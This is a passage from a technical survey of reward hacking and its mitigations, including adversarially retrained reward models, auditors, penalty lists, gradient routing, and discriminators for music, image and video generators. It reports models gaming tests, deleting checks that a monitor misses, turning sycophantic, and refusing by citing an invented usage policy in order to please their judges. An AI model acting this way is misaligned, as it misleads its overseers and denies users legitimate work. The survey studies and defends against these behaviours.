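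The policy had learned to exploit both judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Liu and colleagues discovered the exploit by examining the outputs, because the gold reward did not reveal it.

Some exploits are simple to fix once a developer finds them. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this in later runs.

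## Reward models retrained on outputs that fooled them

Developers can avoid losing a training run to reward hacking by searching for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. They add the outputs that the reward model overrates to its training data as bad examples, then retrain it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025), from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, presents a procedure of this kind called Adv-RM.

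### How Adv-RM finds errors

Adv-RM trains a separate policy, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. The target is the reward model that the developer wants to repair. The comparison model can be as similar as a copy trained on the same data in a different order. Adv-RM standardizes both models' scores, and the attacker earns

R₁ − λ × R₂

where R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the comparison model's score. This applies only if R₁ is above the average that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, meaning answers from the chat model before reinforcement learning. Any answer below that threshold earns less than any answer above it.

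Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. The hypothetical scores below show why λ is so large and why the threshold matters.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Reward with λ = 1 | Reward with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models like it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad, but the target likes it | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Bad, and both models dislike it | −3 | −3 | 0 | 27 |

With λ = 1, a good answer gives the attacker the highest reward because the two models score it differently. With λ = 10, the highest reward would come from an answer that both models score low, but the threshold excludes such answers. In an ablation, equal weights cut the attacker's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

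Adv-RM then keeps only the answers that clear the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a new training pair, with an ordinary answer that scored above average as the preferred one. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs, none labeled by hand, to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one too. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

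### How well the attacks and the retraining worked

The synthetic experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and target reward models with 8 billion. Under the stricter of two tests, an attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Given four attempts per prompt, the attacker succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and 100% of new ones. A policy trained against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on less than 3%. Ordinary overtraining is therefore a slow way to collect clear errors, since many of the policy's answers were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

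Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the target model preferred the worse answer.

| Target | What it overrated | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Answers that repeated the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of long answers | 83% | 71% | 24% |
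| Nemotron 340B | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper summarizes these rates as over 80%, which is about right for the human judges, who rated 50 answers per method. The 24% may mean that gibberish deep in a long answer also fooled the Llama judge. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't assume that a list of exploits for someone else's reward model covers their own.

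The researchers did not retrain these three large models, so the evidence that retraining helps comes from 8-billion-parameter reward models, including some trained on real human preferences. Policies trained against the retrained versions kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only slightly. Adv-RM therefore mostly delays overoptimization, which still helps a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

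Results were best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more, perhaps because the attacker's answers are so alike that the reward model overfits to them. Two rounds of Adv-RM also triple the training compute, from 224 GPU hours (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy) to 672, because each round adds 224 hours to train an attacker and a new reward model.

### What disagreement between reward models reveals

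Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models being a sign of low quality, and Bukharin and colleagues tested when that holds. They trained two reward models on the same data and compared their disagreement with the gold score. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement explained about 0.25% of the variation in quality. On the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement explained about half of the variation.

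Training a policy on the average score of several reward models minus a penalty for disagreement can favor a mediocre answer over a good one. Suppose two models give a good answer scores of 2 and 0, and both give a mediocre answer 0.5. The good answer has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to 0 and leaves the mediocre answer at 0.5. If disagreement is almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers, the penalty will often make such swaps for no reason, especially early in training, when nearly all answers are ordinary.

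Disagreement seems more useful when only extreme values trigger a response. If it is normally distributed on ordinary answers, a cutoff 1.96 standard deviations above the mean affects about 2.5% of them and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Adv-RM uses disagreement this way to select training examples, not as part of the policy's reward.

However, the figure of −0.70 may not apply to other policies. The attacker was trained to lower the comparison model's score, so a large disagreement here mostly means that the comparison model scored the answer low, and that low score was usually correct. An ordinary policy gets no reward for producing answers that a comparison model scores low, so it may just as well find answers that both models overrate.

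Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can't detect. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is specific to that judge. If the parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement at all. Two hypothetical panels of three judges show how misleading this can be.

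| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The panel with a tenth of the disagreement has three times the error.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires either outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the judges. One stronger judge isn't enough, because random errors in its scores can't be distinguished from an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

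Adv-RM has the same limitation, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker receives little reward for an answer that both reward models overrate, so such an answer never becomes a training example.

### Searching with the reward model's own scores

REFORM avoids the comparison model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take the label from the policy that wrote the answer. They train one policy on the human preferences and another on the same preferences reversed, and assume that the reversed policy writes bad answers. The reward model then steers the reversed policy towards bad answers that score highly. At each position the search considers the policy's k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

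r(text so far + token) + α × log(probability of the token)

where r is the reward model's score and α sets how strongly the search favors fluent text. The same search in the opposite direction makes the normal policy write good answers that score low. Adv-RM doesn't look for errors of that kind, which can teach a policy to avoid something useful.

Reward models learn to score finished answers, so their scores for partial text are only rough. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore score each finished answer again and keep it only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair. They run the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what it learns.

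On one dataset, this added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537. RRM, an older method that makes new pairs by borrowing answers from other prompts, used 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary models or those trained with RRM, except when the alteration was capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be chance.

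These tests provide little evidence about reward hacking because the researchers chose the changes (misspellings and padding) themselves instead of having a policy find them through training. Policies trained with the repaired reward model were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, but the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so it is unclear whether longer training would have led to hacking. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness and say that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

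REFORM could in principle find an error shared by all reward models, because it uses only one reward model in its search. But it searches only among tokens to which a policy assigns high probability, so it would probably miss the gibberish that Adv-RM found. The search doesn't require reinforcement learning, though it queries the reward model for every candidate token. With ten candidates per position, a 200-token answer takes 2,000 queries.

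### Training an exploiter and an auditor together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a detector to go with it. Their method pits two networks against each other. The Hacker is a policy that earns

R + 0.5 × log A

minus a KL penalty. R is the frozen reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity, which may contain information that the final score loses.

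The Auditor learns from human-preferred answers as positives and selected Hacker answers as negatives. Not every high-scoring Hacker answer is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues select those that score well above the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction. They measure this direction in the reward model's internal activity and compare it with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A buffer keeps up to 1,000 earlier exploits that the Auditor failed to recognize. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only while its average estimate for the Hacker's answers is above 0.5. This resembles the pausing rule in the Stanford code experiment, but the Auditor resumes training as soon as the Hacker fools it more often than not.

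Once this contest ends, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At γ = 2, a score of 5 would become about 4.0 for the typical genuine answer and 0.2 for the typical exploit. The formula only makes sense for positive scores. A score of −5 would become about −4.0 for the genuine answer and −0.2 for the exploit, so the exploit would receive the higher reward.

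The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks, which test for sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code that games visible tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gamed tests | Pass@1 on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1 |
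| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4 |

The last two rows both use the Hacker's answers, so the gap between them suggests that a separate detector makes better use of the same exploits than retraining does. Beigi and colleagues explain the gap by saying that retraining is a one-time fix the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can learn to fool it just as it can learn to fool a fixed reward model, even if the Auditor's earlier training against the Hacker has made this harder.

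It therefore matters how well the Auditor detects exploits it was not trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.76, but transfer to or from gamed tests gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Hacking generalized more easily than detection. Training a Hacker only to game tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

The method needs access to the reward model's internal activity, so it can't be used with models available only through an API. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. Beigi and colleagues note that the Auditor may miss failures that come from the preference data. For example, if people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor's positive examples will include flattery.

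### New exploits after retraining

Adv-RM's attacks come from one attacker, which starts from one model and is guided by one comparison model. When those attacks stop succeeding, a different attacker might still find errors. The same doubt applies to Master-RM, the judge retrained on truncated answers.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested retraining directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counselor's replies to patients, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout training, while scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health conversations, rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the replies started with "Okay".

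They collected a list of 20 behaviors that the reward model seemed to overrate and built about 15,000 training pairs from the policy's own outputs. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and none of the behaviors, and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

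A policy trained against the new reward model also hacked it. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, mostly because of different behaviors from those on the first list. The retraining seems to have fixed many of the errors it targeted without making the reward model safe to optimize. This is one experiment with one round of retraining, and the pairs came from ordinary training rather than a dedicated attacker, so Adv-RM might have done better. But Baldo and colleagues used about 15 times as many pairs as one round of Adv-RM.

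The Dynalize method searches for exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can add one penalty for a behavior that the reward model appears to reward. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 points for each match. Late in training, the policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 when trained with the reward model alone. In a similar experiment on stories, it scored 60.8 on a writing benchmark with Dynalize and 56.0 without it. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize can penalize a behavior only after it has appeared in several answers and a language model has detected it.

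Any method that penalizes known exploits can also make unknown ones more attractive. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an arithmetic game similar to the puzzles that Damani and colleagues used. The model must reach a target using each given number once, and it returns a test along with its solution. It can cheat by replacing the test or by deleting the line that checks whether each number appears once. Ward and colleagues used a monitor that detects only replaced tests.

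Before reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model cheated 4.7% of the time. When they subtracted a penalty for each cheat that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers, which the monitor did not detect. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. Without a penalty, the two cheats earn the same reward, so a model that already replaces the test gains nothing by switching. The penalty makes deleting the check more rewarding.

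Penalties can work when detection is good. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this game as a test of reward hacking, found that flat penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 held the cheating rate below 20% and let the true reward keep improving. Those experiments relied on some access to the true reward or to whether an answer was a hack, and a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have that information.

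### Removing what a model learns from detected hacks

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, which uses the monitor without changing the reward. It freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. Both are active while the model writes its training answers. If the monitor flags an answer, the update from that answer changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other answers update both adapters. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

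Because a flagged answer keeps its full reward, training gives the model no incentive to hide its cheating from the monitor. During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. Deleting the forget adapter brought cheating of all kinds down to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the share of puzzles the model solved rose from 60% to 79%. Training the same two adapters without the monitor and then deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the drop to 1.6% depended on routing the updates.

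GRAFT also limits cheating that the monitor misses, but the reason is less obvious because those answers do update the retain adapter. In the arithmetic game, it is probably because the model had settled on replacing the test and rarely tried anything else. Ward and colleagues offer two more explanations, though they describe their evidence for both as limited. The forget adapter may already make an undetected hack so probable that training on it changes little, or it may absorb most of the change because it already contains features related to hacking.

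They also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy settings. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". Training with a penalty led the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six settings, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any other method they tried, but often learned the real task less well than models trained with a penalty.

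GRAFT needs the model to produce some honest answers. In a sorting task where the model came to cheat on every prompt, it had no honest attempts to learn from, and deleting the forget adapter could not give it the missing skill. A penalty did slightly better on that task. Honest answers also update the forget adapter, so it can learn useful skills that are lost when it is deleted. Most GRAFT runs included some training with the forget adapter switched off, either in a setting without exploits or with penalties for detected exploits. Without this training, performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy settings but was unaffected in the arithmetic game.

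The experiments also favored GRAFT in some respects. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, and they did not measure how common such settings are. When only half of the arithmetic prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. It adds an instruction during training meant to elicit the unwanted behavior, and removes the instruction afterwards.

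The reinforcement learning runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single answer, and monitors that followed simple rules with a known gap. The one larger test fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When a prompt told the models to hack, the fine-tuned model never did, while the untrained model hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. In the arithmetic game, a program computed the reward and only two or three exploits were available. A learned reward model could have many more, and a monitor would have to recognize enough of them for the forget adapter to learn what they have in common.

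## Music and image generators with a discriminator added as a safeguard

Developers can also add a discriminator to keep a generator from exploiting a different reward. The generator trains on the sum of that reward and the discriminator's score, so an unnatural output that earns a high reward should get a low score from the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) tests this method, called GAPT, on a model that accompanies a live melody with chords.

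### A chord generator that played safe

The model and the musician play at the same time. Each step lasts a sixteenth note, and the model must choose its chord before it receives the melody note for that step. Wu and colleagues first trained the model on existing songs. Finished songs contain few mistakes, so the model got no practice at recovering from its own. They then trained it with PPO on accompaniments it had generated itself.

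The main reward measured coherence, meaning how well the chords fit the melody. It came from networks trained to distinguish real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones. Simple rules subtracted points for invalid output, long silences, stopping early, and playing one chord more than four times in a row.

With these rewards alone, the model tended to repeat a few simple chords that fit the melody. A musician who tried ReaLchords, an earlier system trained in a similar way, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords doesn't break the rule against repetition. The coherence reward correctly scored such chords as fitting the melody, but it didn't reward variety.

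GAPT adds a discriminator that receives only the chords and estimates the probability, D, that they came from a human-written song. The full reward is

coherence reward + rule penalties − log(1 − D)

with equal weight on each part. The last term is the adversarial reward. It is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5, and 2.3 when D is 0.9.

### Deciding when to update the discriminator

For the first 200 policy updates, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average adversarial reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D above 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, if every output has the same D. The Stanford code project used a similar rule to pause its discriminator's training.

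The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates, so it was frozen for most of the run.

A discriminator that learns too fast gives no usable signal. If it scores one chord sequence 0.01 and a better one 0.02, their adversarial rewards differ by only 0.01, and ordinary variation in the coherence reward would hide that difference. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.5, the rewards would differ by 0.18.

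But if the discriminator is held back for too long, the policy can exploit its errors. Suppose ordinary chord sequences earn an adversarial reward of 0.5 and the policy finds a worthless kind that earns 4. The average reward passes the rule's threshold of 1.0 once about 14% of the outputs are worthless, or 55 in a batch of 384. If the rule averaged D instead, with a threshold of 0.63, about 41% of the outputs would have to be worthless. The logarithm increases the reward for badly overrated outputs, but it also means they trigger the rule sooner.

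An average adversarial reward above 1.0 is a good sign that the discriminator is out of date. For an ideal discriminator, the reward, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + p_data/p_gen). The average of p_data/p_gen over generated outputs is at most 1, and the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the average reward can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, apart from sampling noise. An average above that means the discriminator is overrating the policy's chords, but the rule leaves the discriminator frozen when the average is between 0.69 and 1.0.

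### Results in simulation and with musicians

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the current chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns in a set of chord sequences. The learned partner in the table is a second model that improvises a melody and adapts to the chords.

| Chords from | Harmony, fixed melodies | Diversity | Harmony, learned partner | Diversity | Harmony, musicians | Diversity |
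|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.650 | 18.1 | 0.448 | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.626 | 7.5 | 0.462 | 9.8 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.540 | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.648 | 12.9 | 0.467 | 11.8 |
| Human-written songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | – | – | – | – |

On fixed melodies, the discriminator restored most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed. Over three training runs, average diversity was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap several times the variation between runs. Harmony rose from 0.477 to 0.497, but this gain is less certain because GAPT's runs varied by almost as much. The diversity score depends on a chord encoder from one of the reward models, so it isn't fully independent of training.

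The supervised model did best with the learned partner, perhaps because the partner had learned to accommodate the chords it received. With human musicians, the supervised model had the lowest harmony of the three systems.

Twelve experienced musicians played with GAPT, ReaLchords and the supervised model without knowing which was which. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. ReaLchords also trained on fewer songs and without an entropy bonus, so these ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

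Wu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty was not enough to prevent the collapse in diversity. The version without the discriminator kept both the penalty and the entropy bonus but still became repetitive. However, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 would have produced a penalty of only 0.1. They don't report results with a stronger penalty.

### Why two rewards are harder to exploit

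The coherence reward and the discriminator tend to fail on different outputs. Two safe chords can fit a melody well, but they don't resemble a human progression. A progression copied from a famous song would score well with the discriminator, but it would usually clash with the melody and lose coherence reward. The policy can exploit the combined reward only by finding chords that both networks overrate, or that one overrates by enough to offset the other's low score.

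Suppose repetitive chords get 0.4 more coherence reward than a varied progression, and D is 0.1 for the repetitive chords and 0.5 for the varied progression. The varied progression gets 0.59 more reward from the discriminator, so its total reward is 0.19 higher.

This protection is limited because the reward −log(1 − D) is never negative. Repetitive chords can score at most 0.69 below a progression with D = 0.5, so if their coherence reward were 0.8 higher, their total reward would be higher even at D = 0. A reward of log D has no lower bound and could outweigh any advantage in coherence, but it would also give good chords a very low reward if the discriminator underrated them.

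The weight given to each reward also matters. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the adversarial reward, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity did not improve. *RealGen* (2025) combines three rewards for an image generator, two from detectors of synthetic images and one for how well the image matches the prompt. It standardizes each reward within a group of images before adding them, so a reward can't dominate just because its values have a wider range.

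### Flaws that both rewards miss

When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties from GAPT, the policy began to exploit both the coherence reward and the discriminator with the same invalid sequences, which broke the format for starting and holding a chord. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. As with the parser for the Stanford code generator, an exact check prevented a failure that the learned scores had allowed.

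Wu and colleagues don't report the discriminator's scores for these sequences, so it isn't clear why the discriminator failed to learn that they were fake. The update rule may have kept it frozen, or it may have learned too slowly.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that different rewards for images can fail to penalize the same flaws. They trained an image generator with HPS, which predicts human preferences, and with GDino, which uses an object detector to check that the picture contains the objects in the prompt. HPS alone led to oversaturated colors, and GDino alone led to simple scenes centered on the objects. Training on both gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the pictures still had duplicated limbs and distorted objects.

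To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with such flaws. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is close to chance. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Adding the two rewards can't supply information about distortion that neither contains.

Hong and colleagues then created a third reward by optimizing a prompt that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. This reward identified the clean picture about 80% of the time. Adding it to the other two rewards raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

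### Turning a preference model into a discriminator

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, using only a score for each finished image, or by passing the discriminator's gradient back to the generator, as in the original generative adversarial network.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 with reinforcement learning. Their first reward was PickScore, a model trained on human choices between images. They collected high-quality reference images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever Stable Diffusion 3's images scored higher on average than the reference images, they treated this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's vision network to score the reference images higher.

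Expert raters preferred the image quality of the generator trained with reward model updates over that of the generator trained against the frozen PickScore in 70% of comparisons. This difference did not show up in the original PickScore, which rose from 21.70 to 22.78 with updates and to 22.82 without them.

The updates did not remove every bias. Mao and colleagues report that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3. Adding a KL penalty to the frozen version held PickScore to 21.84, so the penalty also prevented most of the intended improvement.

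They got better results by replacing PickScore with a discriminator built on DINO, a vision model trained on images without human labels. They kept DINO frozen and trained a small classifier on its features, with ten classifier updates per generator update. The classifier scores both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, so local flaws can lower the reward. Raters preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those of the original model's images in 72.4% of comparisons, and accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 69%.

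### A discriminator for FLUX.1-dev that the generator exploited

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev, a larger image generator, to imitate 13,000 pictures made by a Google model. They compared a discriminator updated during training with a frozen reward model of the same architecture. The reward model had been trained to score the Google pictures higher than FLUX's own, so it was in effect a frozen discriminator. In the runs below, the generator received the discriminator's gradient.

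| Training | Steps | Prompt following | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the Google pictures | – | 58.2 | 9.28 |
| Frozen discriminator | 50 | 59.8 | 10.18 |
| Frozen discriminator | 400 | 58.0 | 8.90 |
| Updated discriminator | 400 | 62.2 | 10.82 |
| Updated discriminator | 800 | 63.4 | 11.17 |

The generator trained against the frozen discriminator improved briefly and then got worse while its reward kept rising. By step 400 it scored below the fine-tuned model on both measures. Ma and colleagues conclude that 13,000 pictures were too few to train a reliable fixed reward. The updated discriminator learned from the same pictures, but its negatives changed as the generator did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two discriminators also trained with different losses.

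The choice of discriminator also mattered. When the generator received gradients, a discriminator built on DINOv3, a newer version of DINO, gave the weakest results, with a prompt-following score of 60.7, while one built on FLUX itself reached 62.7. Ma and colleagues suggest that the DINOv3 discriminator was easier to hack because it had less capacity, and that it could not measure whether a picture matched its prompt because it received no text. But when the generator received only scores, the DINOv3 version did better than the FLUX version, 64.2 to 63.3, so the lack of text can't be the whole explanation. Gradients may also have led the generator to small changes that raised the discriminator's score but that a person would not notice.

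Training on scores alone improved faster, but collapsed after about 450 steps even though the discriminator was still learning. Ma and colleagues extended this training to 800 steps by ignoring images that had drifted unusually far from the reference model. With gradients and an updated discriminator, training was still improving at 2,000 steps.

They also used the discriminator alongside a frozen reward from HPSv3, a model of human preferences, as Wu and colleagues had done with their own frozen reward. Training on HPSv3 alone gave a prompt-following score of 58.5, and adding the discriminator raised it to 60.9. The evidence of hacking without the discriminator comes mostly from the pictures, which were oversaturated and had unnatural fine detail. The prompt-following score in that run was no lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the score alone would not have revealed a problem.

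### Updating is not always enough

A video experiment shows that a generator can also collapse when trained against a reward model that keeps learning. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a network that scores the generator's compressed, partly noisy internal representation, which avoids the computation needed to produce the full video.

With a frozen reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. At step 500, generated videos scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.55 for real videos. Su and colleagues explain that the generator had moved outside the range of videos the reward model had learned to judge.

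They then updated the reward model during training. Motion rose at first, to 84 at step 350, but dropped to 17 by step 450. With a lower generator learning rate, the same thing happened more slowly.

CoRe rewards the generator for raising its reward-model score to that of a matched real video, but not for exceeding it. This removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model, since exploits typically score above real examples. Two further terms keep the generator close to real videos. At step 600, the motion score was 87, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, compared with the original model's 81.4. Image quality was still lower than the original's, at 64.4 compared with 67.9.

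In CoRe, Su and colleagues also added low-quality real videos, such as ones with unstable motion, to the reward model's negative examples, so the reward model can't succeed just by recognizing which videos are generated.

### Resetting the reference model

Some methods for training image generators regularly update the KL penalty's reference model towards the current generator, because comparisons with a very different model become unreliable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how these updates compound the effect of a fixed reward.

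Recall that the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds, the result is

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(K × r(y)/β)

where π_0 is the original model. This is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty only 1/K as strong. With β = 1, the worthless one-in-a-million output from the earlier example, which the reward scores 5 points above everything else, spreads as follows.

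| Rounds | Equivalent β for a single round | Share of outputs that are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 99.8% |

A developer who measures KL divergence only from the latest reference could miss the total drift, since each round starts again from zero.

The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that the reference is then replaced completely. Many methods move the reference only part of the way, which slows the compounding. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 for legible text and used a reference that followed the generator quickly, the pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, as expected.

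Their remedy is a second KL penalty that ties the generator to the original model. In the idealized calculation, this stops the compounding. As K grows, the factor multiplying r(y) in the exponent levels off at 1/β₀, where β₀ is the strength of the second penalty. The moving reference then affects how quickly the factor approaches this limit, but not the limit itself.

Zhu and colleagues make the second penalty stronger for images with high rewards, where exploitation is most likely. Their generator rendered text with 92% accuracy, up from 59% for the original model, and its score on a separate model of human preferences stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached 97% accuracy, but its preference score fell to −0.81.

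A moving reference doesn't always lead to visible hacking. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the penalty selectively, also updates its reference periodically. On FLUX.1-dev, its images kept their quality while those from a standard method gained unwanted details.

A discriminator that keeps learning also changes how the reward compounds, because the exponent contains the sum of the scores from each round instead of K copies of one score. If an exploit scores 5 points above everything else in the first round and 5 points below in the second, it returns to its original probability. With a frozen reward, the second round would have multiplied its advantage by another factor of 148.
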